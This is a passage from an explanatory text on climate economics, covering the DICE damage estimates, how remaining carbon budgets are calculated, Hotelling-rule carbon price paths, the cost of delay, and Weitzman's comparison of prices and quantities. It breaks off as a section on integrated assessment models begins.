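DICE-2023 includes tipping points by adding a loss of 1 per cent of output at 3 degrees, a figure from *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021). Without it, damage at 3 degrees would be 2.1 per cent, the same as in DICE-2016. Hänsel and colleagues combined the DICE-2016 damage figure with a modern climate model and found an optimum just under 3 degrees, so tipping points probably lower the DICE-2023 optimum by a few tenths of a degree.

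The economist Steve Keen and colleagues objected that the 2021 study's conclusions and procedures did not make sense. In *Reply to Keen et al* (2022), Dietz, Rising and colleagues answered that Keen's group seemed to assume that the true impacts were larger. But they agreed that their own numbers were "probable underestimates", because the study left out some tipping points, some of the links between them and some of the ways they do harm. Both sides therefore expect the true figure to be higher, but neither the study nor the reply establishes how much higher.

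The form of the damage function may matter more than the size of the loss added for tipping points. In DICE-2023 that loss rises smoothly with temperature, from 0.44 per cent at 2 degrees to 1 per cent at 3 degrees. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* attributes the gap between its optimum and the two-degree limit to the absence of a kink in damage at 2 degrees. A model that assumes smooth damage cannot test whether catastrophe becomes likely beyond the limit, because the assumption rules that out.

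### The case against strict targets

Richard Tol is among the economists who find that strict targets cost more than they are worth. In *Costs and Benefits of the Paris Climate Targets* (2023), he put the cost of meeting them at 3.8–5.6 per cent of world output in 2100 and the benefit at 2.8–3.2 per cent. He noted that both estimates rest on unrealistic assumptions. He estimated the cost as if governments would choose the cheapest possible policies, and the benefit as if people would become no less vulnerable to the climate. Correcting either assumption would strengthen his case, by raising the cost or lowering the benefit. He found that the benefits exceed the costs only with a low discount rate and strong aversion to risk.

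Tol's estimated benefits are close to those in DICE-2023, where a two-degree limit reduces damage in 2100 from 4.4 to 1.4 per cent of output, a benefit of 3 per cent. But ending emissions in 2100 costs 2.7 per cent of output in DICE-2023, well below Tol's range. Their results for the limit in that year differ mainly because of this gap in abatement costs, though public debate about such studies tends to focus on damage and discounting.

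A comparison for a single year also leaves out costs and benefits in other years. Abatement costs come early, while much of the damage that abatement prevents would come after 2100, so a lower discount rate favours the limit even if the figures for 2100 stay the same.

The Stern Review of 2006 reached the opposite conclusion to Tol's. It estimated that unchecked climate change would be equivalent to losing at least 5 per cent of world consumption for ever, and perhaps 20 per cent, while strong action would cost about 1 per cent of output a year. The review recommended stabilising greenhouse gases within a range equivalent to 450–550 parts per million of CO2, rather than at a single optimum, because it judged that the risk of severe damage would be too large above that range and that abatement costs would rise too steeply below it. Stern's very low rate of pure time preference contributed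 heavily to the high damage estimate. The range also does not support a two-degree limit, since its upper end would probably have led to more warming than that.

### What a match between optimum and target shows

When the studies use similar discount rates, their results agree more closely than their headlines suggest. The table compares three versions of DICE with discount rates that average roughly 4 per cent over this century.

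| Version | Damage at 3 degrees | Optimal warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| DICE-2016 with new climate model | 2.1% of output | Just under 3 degrees |
| DICE-2023 | 3.1% of output | 2.6 degrees |
| DICE-2016 with new climate model and higher damage | 6.7% of output | 2.2 degrees |

The versions differ in other ways too. For example, DICE-2023 measures warming from an earlier date, which makes its temperatures slightly higher. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the modellers disagreed mainly about damage. An optimum near two degrees shows that the limit is consistent with a particular set of assumptions about damage, discounting and cost. It gives the limit independent support only if there are separate reasons to prefer those assumptions. Since other defensible assumptions give optima from 1.4 to about 4 degrees in the same model, DICE neither confirms nor refutes the limit.

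Even an exact match with the two-degree limit would be looser than it appears, because Hänsel's optimum of 2.0 degrees is a central estimate from a model that ignores uncertainty about the climate. Warming could easily turn out higher on the optimal path. Hänsel and colleagues point out that staying below two degrees with a high probability, such as 95 per cent, would require stricter policy than their optimum.

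A defender of cost-benefit analysis can reply that a wide range is still informative, because the losses from setting the limit too high or too low may differ greatly. The next table uses the simplified model to test this reply. For each of four possible damage coefficients, it shows how much worse each limit is than the best policy, as a percentage of income.

| Damage coefficient | Best temperature | Loss from a 2-degree limit | Loss from a 3-degree limit |
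|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 4.2 |

The best temperature varies from 1.3 to 4 degrees across the four cases, but the choice between the two limits is fairly clear. The two-degree limit has the smaller worst loss, and also the smaller average loss if the cases are equally likely. A government could reasonably choose it without knowing which case is true.

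But if abatement costs twice as much, the ranking of the two limits reverses. The worst loss is 4 per cent of income with the two-degree limit and 2 per cent with the three-degree limit, and the average loss is also about twice as large with the stricter limit. A wide range of optima can therefore help a government choose a limit if it knows the cost of abatement fairly well. The gap between Tol's costs and those in DICE-2023 is nearly large enough to reverse the ranking, although we can't tell from either figure how quickly clean technology will become cheaper.

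## From a temperature limit to a cumulative carbon budget

A government has to convert a temperature limit into a quantity of emissions before it can set a price to meet that limit. This quantity, the carbon budget, is the total CO2 the world can still emit while keeping a stated chance of staying under the limit. A single total is enough because warming depends mainly on total CO2 emissions to date, and hardly at all on how fast they occurred.

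### Why warming follows total emissions

Two papers in 2009 made this relationship central to climate policy. Myles Allen and colleagues, in *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne*, ran a simple climate model on many emissions paths with different peaks and rates of decline. Peak warming depended on total emissions and barely on their timing. One trillion tonnes of carbon, or 3,670 billion tonnes of CO2, most likely caused 2 degrees of warming, with a 5 to 95 per cent range of 1.3 to 3.9 degrees.

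In *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2 °C*, Malte Meinshausen and colleagues included other greenhouse gases and estimated the chance of passing two degrees for different CO2 totals. The chance was 25 per cent if the world emitted 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2000 and the middle of the century, and 50 per cent if it emitted 1,440 billion tonnes.

The timing of emissions matters little because several effects roughly cancel. Land and oceans take up about half of the CO2 that people emit, and much of the rest stays in the air for centuries. As the concentration rises, each further tonne in the air traps less heat than the one before, but land and oceans also take up a smaller share of new emissions. A tonne therefore adds about the same warming whether people emit it early or late. Once emissions stop, the oceans keep absorbing CO2, which cools the surface,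 but they also draw less heat from the surface as the deep water warms, so the temperature stays roughly level.

Unlike carbon dioxide, methane mostly disappears from the air within about a decade, so its warming depends mainly on the recent rate of emissions, and a running total would be of little use.

Climate scientists call the warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 the transient climate response to cumulative emissions. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a best estimate of 0.45 degrees and a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. At the best estimate, emitting 50 billion tonnes a year for 20 years adds the same 0.45 degrees as emitting 20 billion tonnes a year for 50 years.

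On this estimate, 2 degrees of warming from CO2 alone corresponds to emissions of about 4,400 billion tonnes since pre-industrial times. The 1999 model of Petschel-Held and colleagues allowed about 7,200 billion tonnes, but that figure was based on the temperature centuries later. The newer relationship gives the warming at about the time emissions stop.

### The budget formula

Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, used the IPCC's method to update the remaining budget, B:

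B = (L − H − N − Z)/w − F.

L is the temperature limit, and H is the warming people have caused so far. N is the further warming expected from everything other than CO2, and Z is any warming still to come after CO2 emissions stop. Dividing the remaining degrees by w, the warming per tonne, converts them into tonnes. F corrects for feedbacks that the other terms miss, such as carbon escaping from thawing permafrost.

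For a limit of 1.5 degrees, H is 1.24 degrees, the average human-caused warming for 2016–2025. N is 0.10 degrees and the central estimate of Z is zero, which leaves 0.16 degrees. At 0.45 degrees per 1,000 billion tonnes, that is about 356 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade. People emitted 213 billion tonnes in the second half of the decade, and F is another 7 billion, which leaves about 136 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. Forster and colleagues report 130 billion, and rounding could explain the difference.

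So little room remains below 1.5 degrees that small changes in the inputs have a large effect on the budget. Each hundredth of a degree corresponds to 22 billion tonnes, or about half a year of emissions. If the world warmed by another 0.06 degrees after emissions stopped, there would be no budget left.

The value of N also depends on future policy on emissions other than CO2, such as methane from cattle and gas leaks and nitrous oxide from fertiliser. The calculation assumes that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane emissions by about half, nitrous oxide by a fifth and sulphur dioxide by four-fifths. Sulphur dioxide forms particles that reflect sunlight, so cutting it exposes warming that the pollution had masked. Depending on how far these other emissions fall, the CO2 budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is more than the entire budget for 1.5 degrees.

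### How much is left

The table gives Forster and colleagues' carbon budgets from the start of 2026, in billions of tonnes of CO2. The years in brackets show how long each budget would last at the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year.

| Limit | 50% chance of staying below | 67% chance | 83% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 degrees | 130 (3 years) | 80 (2 years) | 30 (under 1 year) |
| 1.7 degrees | 500 (12 years) | 390 (9 years) | 300 (7 years) |
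| 1.9 degrees | 860 (20 years) | 700 (17 years) | 560 (13 years) |
| 2.0 degrees | 1,050 (25 years) | 860 (20 years) | 690 (16 years) |

The Global Carbon Project, an international research network that tracks emissions and natural uptake, makes its own estimate. Its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) put the budget for 1.5 degrees at 150 billion tonnes in November 2026, about three and a half years of emissions at the 43.3 billion tonnes it projected for the year. The previous edition estimated 170 billion tonnes for 1.5 degrees and 1,055 billion for 2 degrees, both from January 2026. The two groups almost agree on 2 degrees. Their estimates for 1.5 degrees differed by 40 billion tonnes at the same date, nearly a year of emissions, but a difference of 0.02 degrees in the inputs is enough to produce such a gap.

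Warming may not reach 1.5 degrees in the year the budget runs out, because other gases and delayed effects also influence the temperature. Human-caused warming was 1.37 degrees in 2025 and rising by 0.27 degrees a decade. At that rate, it would reach 1.5 degrees around 2030.

### The accepted chance of failure

The columns of the table differ because nobody knows exactly how much a tonne of CO2 warms the world. At 0.63 degrees per 1,000 billion tonnes, the top of the IPCC's likely range, the calculation for 1.5 degrees leaves 34 billion tonnes instead of 136 billion. This is close to the 30 billion in the 83 per cent column. A government that wants a better chance of staying below the limit has to assume a more sensitive climate, which means a smaller budget.

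Even for the looser limit of 2 degrees, the budget is 2,300 billion tonnes for a 10 per cent chance of success and 600 billion for a 90 per cent chance. In the table, a 67 per cent chance of staying below 2 degrees gives the same budget, 860 billion tonnes, as a 50 per cent chance of staying below 1.9. Two governments could therefore allow the same emissions under different limits, or differ by hundreds of billions of tonnes under the same limit. The Paris Agreement doesn't specify a probability for its temperature goal, so it doesn't settle which budget applies.

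Climate scientists can estimate the chance of crossing the temperature limit under each carbon budget, but not which chance is acceptable, which depends on how bad crossing the limit would be and how much it would cost to emit less. Accepting a 50 per cent chance would be reckless if catastrophe began abruptly at 2 degrees, but it may be a reasonable basis for planning if 2 degrees is a focal point and 2.1 is only slightly worse.

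The stated probabilities are also too optimistic, because they cover only the uncertainty in warming per tonne of CO2. When Forster and colleagues allowed for other uncertainties, such as warming after emissions stop, some budgets for a high probability of staying within a low temperature limit became negative. A negative budget means the world would pass the limit even if CO2 emissions stopped today.

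### What makes a carbon budget usable

Despite these uncertainties, CO2 is unusually well suited to a budget. A similar scheme, such as a cap on the total risk of AI catastrophe, would need some counterpart to the features that make a carbon budget work.

The first is a common unit. A tonne of CO2 from a Polish power station warms the world as much as a tonne from a Brazilian forest fire. Sulphur dioxide is different, because a tonne that falls on a sensitive lake does more harm than a tonne that falls on the sea. Because the source of CO2 does not matter, tonnes from different emitters can be added up, and a tonne less from one country offsets a tonne more from another. The same is true of tonnes emitted in different years, so a government can consider the cheapest time to cut as well as the cheapest place.

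Emissions from fossil fuels are also fairly easy to measure. The carbon in a fuel determines how much CO2 it produces, so a government can work out most of its country's emissions from records of fuel use. Forster and colleagues put the uncertainty in global emissions at 8 per cent either way for fossil fuels and industry, and 70 per cent for CO2 from changes in land use, such as clearing forest.

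A finite total also means that emissions have to fall to net zero, where removals of CO2 match remaining emissions. In the earlier example of a pollutant that decays by 3 per cent a year, a country could emit 40 tonnes a year for ever without raising the stock. The warming from CO2 hardly fades, so any constant rate of net emissions above zero eventually uses up any budget.

The size of the budget also helps to set the date of net zero. If emissions fall in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes a year, the world emits half as much as it would at a constant rate, so the budget lasts twice as long. The two-degree budget of 1,050 billion tonnes then lasts 50 years, until about 2076, while the 1.5-degree budget of 130 billion tonnes lasts only about six years. If the world waits ten years before starting to cut, it has to reach net zero ten years earlier to stay within the two-degree budget,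 in about 2066, and emissions have to fall to zero in 30 years instead of 50.

### Counting forests twice

Land-use emissions have a large measurement error, and climate scientists and governments also count them differently. Trees grow faster when there is more CO2 in the air. Climate scientists treat this extra growth as part of the natural uptake that the budget already accounts for. Governments count the same growth in managed forests as a human removal in their national inventories, the official accounts they submit to the United Nations.

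As a result, the inventories show land use removing 3.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year over the past decade, while the scientific estimate shows it adding 5 billion. The gap of nearly 9 billion tonnes is about a fifth of annual emissions. If every government reached net zero by its own inventory while forests kept absorbing carbon at the present rate, emissions by the budget's definition would still be almost 9 billion tonnes a year. Researchers can convert between the two sets of figures, but a government that compares its inventory directly with a share of the global budget will overestimate its progress.

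### Dividing the budget between countries

Warming depends on total emissions, so climate science can't determine how to divide the carbon budget among countries. According to the Global Carbon Project, China produces 32 per cent of fossil CO2 emissions. It would receive about 340 billion tonnes of the 1,050 billion tonne budget for 2 degrees if shares were proportional to present emissions. If they were proportional to population, it would receive about 180 billion, because it has about 17 per cent of the world's people. Giving everyone an equal share of all emissions since 1850 would leave the United States with nothing, because it has already used more than its share.

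Each rule for sharing the budget has a moral argument behind it, and each country can find a rule that suits it. Suppose two countries have equal populations and one produces 80 per cent of the emissions. If the larger emitter claims 80 per cent of the budget based on present emissions, and the smaller one claims half based on population, their claims total 130 per cent. National caps, such as the UK's statutory carbon budgets, can bind each country's emissions without ensuring that the caps together fit within the global total.

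Under the Paris Agreement, governments choose their own targets, and those targets do not add up to the Agreement's goal. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projected 2.7 degrees of warming by 2100 under current policies. Warming would be 2.6 degrees if governments met their 2030 and 2035 targets but did nothing further. If they also achieved every net-zero target they have announced, it would be 1.9 degrees.

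### A budget that changes every year

Budgets also change as scientists revise their estimates. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a budget of 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees, 370 billion more than the latest figure. Emissions account for about 250 billion tonnes of the fall. Most of the rest came from a new estimate of how much warming air pollution had been masking.

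Revisions can also enlarge a budget. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) notes that the budget for 1.5 degrees stayed at 130 billion tonnes from one year to the next, although the world emitted about 42 billion in between. Estimated human-caused warming had risen less than expected, which almost offset the year's emissions. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the Global Carbon Project also raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because new research found that cement reabsorbs less CO2 than previously thought.

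A revision of 40 billion tonnes changes the budget for 1.5 degrees by almost a third but the budget for 2 degrees by only about 4 per cent. Revisions are therefore a minor problem while a limit is far off but a serious one close to it, when governments most need a firm number. They then have to balance keeping the budget stable against keeping it accurate, as they do with the temperature limit itself.

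### Overshoot

Once a budget is spent, the world can return to the limit only by removing more CO2 than it emits. Overshoot is the period when warming is above the limit. The UN Environment Programme now considers a temporary breach of 1.5 degrees "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* (2026) reports the UN estimate that even returning to 1.5 degrees by the end of the century would require greenhouse gas emissions to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Countries' plans would reduce them by at most 15 per cent.

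Based on the warming per tonne, lowering the temperature by 0.1 degrees would require removing roughly 220 billion tonnes of CO2, or five years of present emissions. Returning to 1.5 degrees from 1.9, Climate Action Tracker's most optimistic projection, would require removing nearly 900 billion tonnes.

The world has very little capacity to lower temperatures by removing carbon dioxide. The Global Carbon Project calculates that new removal methods, which exclude tree planting, offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions each year. That is about 2 million tonnes, and at that rate lowering the temperature by 0.1 degrees would take some 100,000 years. New and restored forests absorb far more, but only about half of what permanent deforestation emits.

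Removals may also not reverse warming as exactly as the formula implies. Forster and colleagues consider it likely that a tonne removed cools about as much as a tonne emitted warms if the overshoot is small, but in some models this holds less well after a large overshoot.

Allowing overshoot also weakens the budget. A company that exceeds its share by 100 tonnes today can promise to remove 100 tonnes in 2080, and if it goes bankrupt first, the obligation falls on everyone else. Under a strict budget, the company would have to cut its emissions now. If companies can borrow without limit against future removals, almost any level of emissions today fits some later schedule of removals.

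Whether overshoot is tolerable depends on what the limit was meant to prevent. If it was mainly meant to prevent damage that rises and falls with the temperature, such as deaths from heat, a short overshoot does limited harm. But extinct species do not return when the temperature falls, and a collapsed ice sheet would take thousands of years to regrow. A limit meant to prevent such losses has to apply to peak warming, not just to warming in 2100.

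## From a carbon budget to a price path

A carbon budget fixes how much CO2 the world can emit in total, but not when. To derive a target-consistent price, economists look for the cheapest way to spread the emissions over time. On the cheapest path, the size of the budget helps set the starting price, and the price then rises every year at the discount rate.

### The Hotelling rule

Suppose the carbon price is $50 today and will be $100 in ten years, and the discount rate is 5 per cent, compounded continuously. Cutting one more tonne today costs $50 and lets the world cut one tonne less in ten years. That saves $100 then, or $61 in present value, so the world should cut more now and less later. If the later price were $70, worth $42 today, it should do the opposite. Neither change saves money if the later price is $82, which is what $50 grows to in ten years at 5 per cent.

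To state this formally, let b be emissions without policy, a(t) the amount cut in year t, C(a) the cost of cutting it, r the discount rate and B the budget. The problem is to minimise the sum of e^(−rt)C(a(t)) over all years, while the sum of b − a(t) stays within B. As long as emissions continue, the cheapest path satisfies

C′(a(t)) = λe^(rt).

C′ is the MAC, and λ is the shadow price of the budget, the amount saved if the budget were one tonne larger. Baumol and Oates found that the MAC should be the same at every plant. With a carbon budget, its present value should be the same in every year.

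The economist Harold Hotelling derived this rule in 1931 for exhaustible resources. A mine owner can sell a tonne of ore now and invest the profit, or leave the ore in the ground. The two choices are equally good only if the profit per tonne rises at the interest rate. In *The cost-efficiency carbon pricing puzzle*, Gollier (2024) treats using up a carbon budget as the same mathematical problem.

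Some economists, including Nordhaus in 1982, added the rate at which CO2 leaves the air to the growth rate of the price. They reasoned that if part of each tonne disappears, a tonne cut today makes room for less than a tonne later. But warming depends on total emissions, so Dietz and Venmans (2017), in *Cumulative carbon emissions*, conclude that the simple rule holds without this correction. Derek Lemoine and Ivan Rudik had argued that the price could rise more slowly because temperature responds to emissions with a long delay. Van der Ploeg (2018), in *The safe carbon budget*, replies that recent climate research finds a much shorter delay than they assumed.

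### A worked example

Suppose that the world would emit 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year without any policy, and that each billion tonnes a year it cuts adds $10 to the MAC. Ending emissions then requires a price of $400. If the price starts at P and rises at the discount rate r, it reaches $400 after T = ln(400/P)/r years, and by then the world has emitted

40T − (400 − P)/(10r) billion tonnes.

With a starting price of $50 and a discount rate of 5 per cent, T is about 42 years. Without a price, the world would have emitted 1,664 billion tonnes in that time. The price path cuts this by 700 billion tonnes, so it fits a budget of 964 billion tonnes. A budget of 509 billion tonnes requires a starting price of $100.

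| | 964 billion tonnes, 5% | 964 billion tonnes, 3% | 509 billion tonnes, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price at the start | $50 | $89 | $100 |
| Price after 10 years | $82 | $121 | $165 |
| Price after 20 years | $136 | $163 | $272 |
| Price after 30 years | $224 | $220 | $400 |
| Emissions end after | 42 years | 50 years | 28 years |

The example ignores technical progress and CO2 removal. If people expect cheaper technology later, the starting price is lower, but the price still rises at the discount rate.

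### Discounting under a fixed target

The first two columns of the table have the same budget, but the starting price is $50 at a discount rate of 5 per cent and $89 at 3 per cent. The price therefore depends on the discount rate even when the target is fixed. A lower rate gives more weight to the cost of future cuts, so the world makes more of its cuts early. At 3 per cent, the price starts higher but rises more slowly, and after 29 years it is below the price at 5 per cent.

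The discount rate can affect the starting price as much as it affects the SCC. Lowering the rate from 5 to 2 per cent raises the starting price in this example from $50 to $124, and it raised the SCC in the simplified calculation from $20 to $50, in both cases a factor of about 2.5. Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, complain that modellers hardly discuss this choice when they turn temperature targets into emissions paths. In their own test, with a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes, going from 5 to 2 per cent raised the current price from $21 to $55. It also cut the overshoot of the budget from 46 to 16 per cent, because at a high discount rate it looks cheap to emit now and remove the carbon decades later.

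The discount rate does not affect the budget. Van der Ploeg regards this as an advantage, since governments can agree on a budget without agreeing on how to weigh future generations. He adds that a government need not choose a rate if it issues permits for the whole budget and lets firms save them. Firms will then hold permits only if they expect the price to rise as fast as the return on other investments. The price's growth therefore depends on the returns investors require, which may not reflect what people owe to later generations. A government that uses a tax has to choose how fast the tax rises.

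Discount rates can also differ between countries. Anthoff, Dennig and Emmerling point out in *On Differentiated Carbon Prices and Discount Rates* that efficient carbon prices then grow at different rates, so they cannot always be equal across countries. If two countries both start at $50 but discount at 3 and 5 per cent, their prices after 20 years are $91 and $136. A uniform world price would be cheaper in that year, but it would break the rule for spreading cuts over time in at least one country.

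### The cost of delay

If the world in the example sets no carbon price for ten years, it emits 400 billion tonnes in that time, 65 billion more than on the path that starts at $50. To stay within the 964 billion tonne budget, it then needs a price of about $91 in year ten, compared with $82 if pricing had begun immediately. The present value of all abatement costs, including the cost of keeping emissions at zero forever, rises by about 5 per cent, from $37.5 trillion to $39.3 trillion.

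Delay costs more when the budget is tight. With 509 billion tonnes, the price in year ten is $226 instead of $165, and the total cost rises by 12 per cent. Longer delays also cost more. After 20 years without a price, the larger budget requires a price of $196 instead of $136, and after 24 years that budget is used up and the price has to go straight to $400. Because the first few years of delay are fairly cheap, each government has an incentive to let the next one introduce the price.

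Gollier estimated the cost of delay for the European Union. He assumed a budget of 49 billion tonnes for 2021–2050, about 13 years of emissions at the 2021 rate. In his model the efficient price is $214 for the first 15 years and is expected to average $362 over the next 15. If the EU instead kept the price at its early 2021 level of $40 for the first 15 years, the expected price after that would have to be $443. The cost of the transition would rise from 1.22 to 1.51 per cent of consumption, an increase of 24 per cent. Starting at $150 would raise the cost by only 3 per cent, so getting the starting price somewhat wrong is much less costly than waiting 15 years to raise it.

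### Adding damage to the limit

These costs of delay leave out climate damage. Two paths with the same total emissions lead to about the same temperature, but the one with higher early emissions gets there sooner and causes more damage along the way. A government that cares about this damage as well as the limit should therefore cut emissions faster than the Hotelling rule implies.

Van der Ploeg shows that the best price is then the sum of two parts. One is the SCC, which in his model grows with the world economy at 2 per cent a year. The other is the shadow price of the budget, which grows at the interest rate of 4.4 per cent. He compares four policies. The last three keep emissions after 2015 within 994 billion tonnes, his budget for a 90 per cent chance of keeping warming below two degrees.

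| Policy | Starting price | Growth a year | Fossil fuel use ends after | Total emissions (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | $12 | 2% | 78 years | 2,328 |
| Limit only | $16 | 4.4% | 47 years | 994 |
| Damage and limit | $22 | 3–4% | 49 years | 994 |
| Damage estimate raised to meet the limit | $34 | 2% | 56 years | 994 |

The damage-based price leads to warming of 2.6 degrees in this model. Pricing the limit alone raises the starting price by only $4, but the price reaches $128 by the end. In the last policy, van der Ploeg treats the limit as evidence that the damage estimate is too low and multiplies the estimate by 2.8, just enough to meet the budget. Under this policy, the price starts highest and rises slowly.

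The prices are low because they come from old damage and cost estimates in a deliberately simple model, but comparing them is still useful. The same budget supports starting prices from $16 to $34, depending on what the government thinks the limit is for. Van der Ploeg adds the two parts because he takes the SCC to cover ordinary losses of output and the limit to cover tipping points. If the SCC already included tipping points, the sum would count some harm twice.

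Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen (2021), in *On current and future carbon prices in a risky world*, found the same pattern when they added uncertainty about economic growth and damage. With a two-degree limit alone, the price started at about $16 a tonne of CO2 and rose at 3.4 per cent a year. Adding damage raised the starting price to about $25 and slowed its rise. Van der Ploeg worked on both studies, so their agreement is not independent evidence for the figures.

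### How fast should an uncertain price rise?

The simple Hotelling rule assumes that everyone knows future abatement costs. Gollier treats early abatement as a risky investment. A firm or country pays today's marginal abatement cost and saves the future one, which may turn out high or low. The value of this investment depends on whether the saving is large when people are rich or when they are poor.

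Suppose that the future MAC is equally likely to be $80 or $120, and that an extra dollar is worth twice as much in a poor future as in a rich one. An early cut saves $100 on average. If the MAC is $120 in the rich future and $80 in the poor one, the cut saves the most money when people need it least, so it is worth only $93 before discounting. If the MAC is instead $120 in the poor future, the cut works like insurance and is worth $107.

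Either case is possible. A boom raises emissions, so meeting the budget requires deeper and more expensive cuts when people are rich. But if clean technology disappoints, or scientists shrink the budget, high abatement costs themselves make people poorer. In Gollier's model for the EU, uncertainty about economic growth matters far more than uncertainty about technology or the budget. The expected price should therefore rise faster than the interest rate. When risks are normally distributed, the growth rate is

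g = r + φπ,

where r is now the risk-free interest rate, π is the extra return that investors demand for bearing the risks of the whole economy, and φ is the percentage change in the MAC that goes with a 1 per cent change in consumption. With r at 1.18 per cent, π at 2.11 per cent and φ at 1.16, this gives about 3.6 per cent. His full calculation, which allows for rare economic disasters, gives 3.5 per cent.

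For a given interest rate, the risk premium lowers the starting price. But uncertainty also makes people more cautious, which lowers the interest rate. When Gollier removed all risk from the model, the interest rate rose to 4.2 per cent and the starting price fell from $214 to $194. So in his model, uncertainty on balance strengthens the case for early cuts.

He also found that prices in 767 model runs collected for the IPCC rose by an average of 7 per cent a year between 2020 and 2050. He concludes that these runs leave too much of the emissions cutting until later, probably because modellers imposed emissions paths they thought politically acceptable. High discount rates in the models could also explain part of the gap, since Emmerling and colleagues urge modellers to use lower ones.

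In Gollier's model, too, fixing the budget does not settle disputes about discounting. The EU's starting price is $215 and grows by 3.5 per cent a year with Nordhaus's values for time preference and risk aversion, but $266 and grows by 1.6 per cent a year with Stern's.

### When the government misjudges the cost

A government usually has to choose its policy before it knows what abatement will cost. Suppose it announces the path from the worked example, $50 rising at 5 per cent a year, but each billion tonnes cut adds $20 to the MAC instead of $10. Firms cut less than expected, and the world emits 1,468 billion tonnes instead of 964 billion, which adds about 0.2 degrees of warming. If the government had issued permits for 964 billion tonnes, emissions would have stayed within the budget, but the price would have started at $100 rather than $50.

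*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) worked out which mistake is worse. In the country from the first worked example, the government expects the MAC to be £100 minus emissions in tonnes. It can tax emissions at the damage-based price or cap them at the level it expects to be best. The table shows what happens if the MAC turns out to be £20 higher than expected at every level of emissions.

| Slope of marginal damage | Best level (tonnes) | Emissions under the tax | Emissions under the cap | Loss from the tax | Loss from the cap |
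|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 87 | 67 | £33 | £133 |
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 50 | £100 | £100 |
| 3 | 30 | 45 | 25 | £450 | £50 |

Higher costs justify somewhat higher emissions. The tax allows too large an increase and the cap allows none. If marginal damage is steep, extra emissions quickly become very harmful, so the cap is safer. If it is flat, holding emissions down wastes money, so the tax is better. Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of a price over a quantity can be written as

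σ²(c − d)/(2c²),

where c is the slope of the MAC, d is the slope of marginal damage and σ² is the variance of the error in the MAC. A price is better if the MAC is steeper than marginal damage, and a quantity is better if marginal damage is steeper. In the table c is 1, so the two do equally well when d is also 1.

Uncertainty about damage does not appear in the formula, because neither a fixed tax nor a fixed cap responds to it. It affects the choice between them only if damage and abatement costs are correlated. If they tend to be high together, firms facing a tax emit more when emissions do the most harm, which strengthens the case for a cap. If damage tends to be low when abatement costs are high, the case for a tax is stronger.

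Weitzman's clearest example of a steep curve is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. A government that offered a price per flight might get too few planes, with disastrous results, or more than it could use. Another example is a river that a little more pollution would make unfit for swimming.

For CO2, the choice between a price and a fixed limit depends on the period. An extra 10 billion tonnes in one year warms the world by about 0.005 degrees. If damage rises with the square of warming, this raises marginal damage at two degrees by only 0.25 per cent, whereas cutting another 10 billion tonnes in the worked example raises the MAC by $100. Marginal damage is nearly flat over a year, which favours a price. Over several decades, an error of 500 billion tonnes could push the world past a dangerous threshold, if there is one near the limit. A government could therefore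 fix the price for a few years at a time and adjust it to keep total emissions within the budget. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* suggests letting firms save permits from year to year as another way to gain flexibility when a pollutant accumulates.

The choice between a price and a fixed limit also depends on whose damage is counted. In Weitzman (2019), *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, each government acting alone applies the slope rule to its own costs and benefits. A country that ignores harm abroad has a flatter damage curve, so it is more likely than the world as a whole to prefer a price.

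### Price floors and ceilings

A government can combine a cap and a tax by issuing a fixed number of permits and limiting how far their price can move. It sells extra permits at a ceiling price and buys permits back at a floor price. The policy works as a cap while the price is between these limits and as a tax when the price reaches either one.

Suppose the country issues permits for 40 tonnes, with an expected price of £60, a floor of £40 and a ceiling of £80. If the MAC turns out £40 higher than expected, the permit price would reach £100 under a strict cap. With the ceiling, the government instead sells 20 extra permits at £80, and emissions rise to 60 tonnes. If marginal damage rises by £1.50 with each extra tonne, the best level of emissions, which was 40 tonnes at the expected MAC, is now 56. The loss relative to that level is £20, compared with £320 under the strict cap and £720 under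 a fixed tax of £60. If the MAC instead turns out £40 lower than expected, the government buys back 20 permits at the floor, and the loss under each policy is the same as when the MAC is £40 higher.

The combination does well because marginal damage rises gradually in this example, so the right response to unexpectedly high costs is to allow a few more emissions. If catastrophe began at 41 tonnes, the 20 extra permits would cause it. Gollier opposes price floors and ceilings for a related reason. A government cannot both keep to a carbon budget and protect investors from whatever price the budget turns out to require. He would let the price move freely and compensate investors for the risk with a price that is expected to grow faster.

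Olijslagers and colleagues stress a drawback of doing so: investors who are unsure of future carbon prices have a reason to wait before building plants that last for decades. A proposal by the American economist Gilbert Metcalf, which Gollier discusses, would give them more certainty by raising the carbon price 4 per cent a year above inflation as long as emissions stayed on course for the target. If emissions went off course, the price would have to change, and investors would face the same uncertainty.

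## Carbon prices in integrated assessment models

In the worked example of a price path, each extra billion tonnes of cuts added $10 to the marginal abatement cost (MAC). In practice, economists usually take this cost from integrated assessment models (IAMs), whose estimates vary widely.

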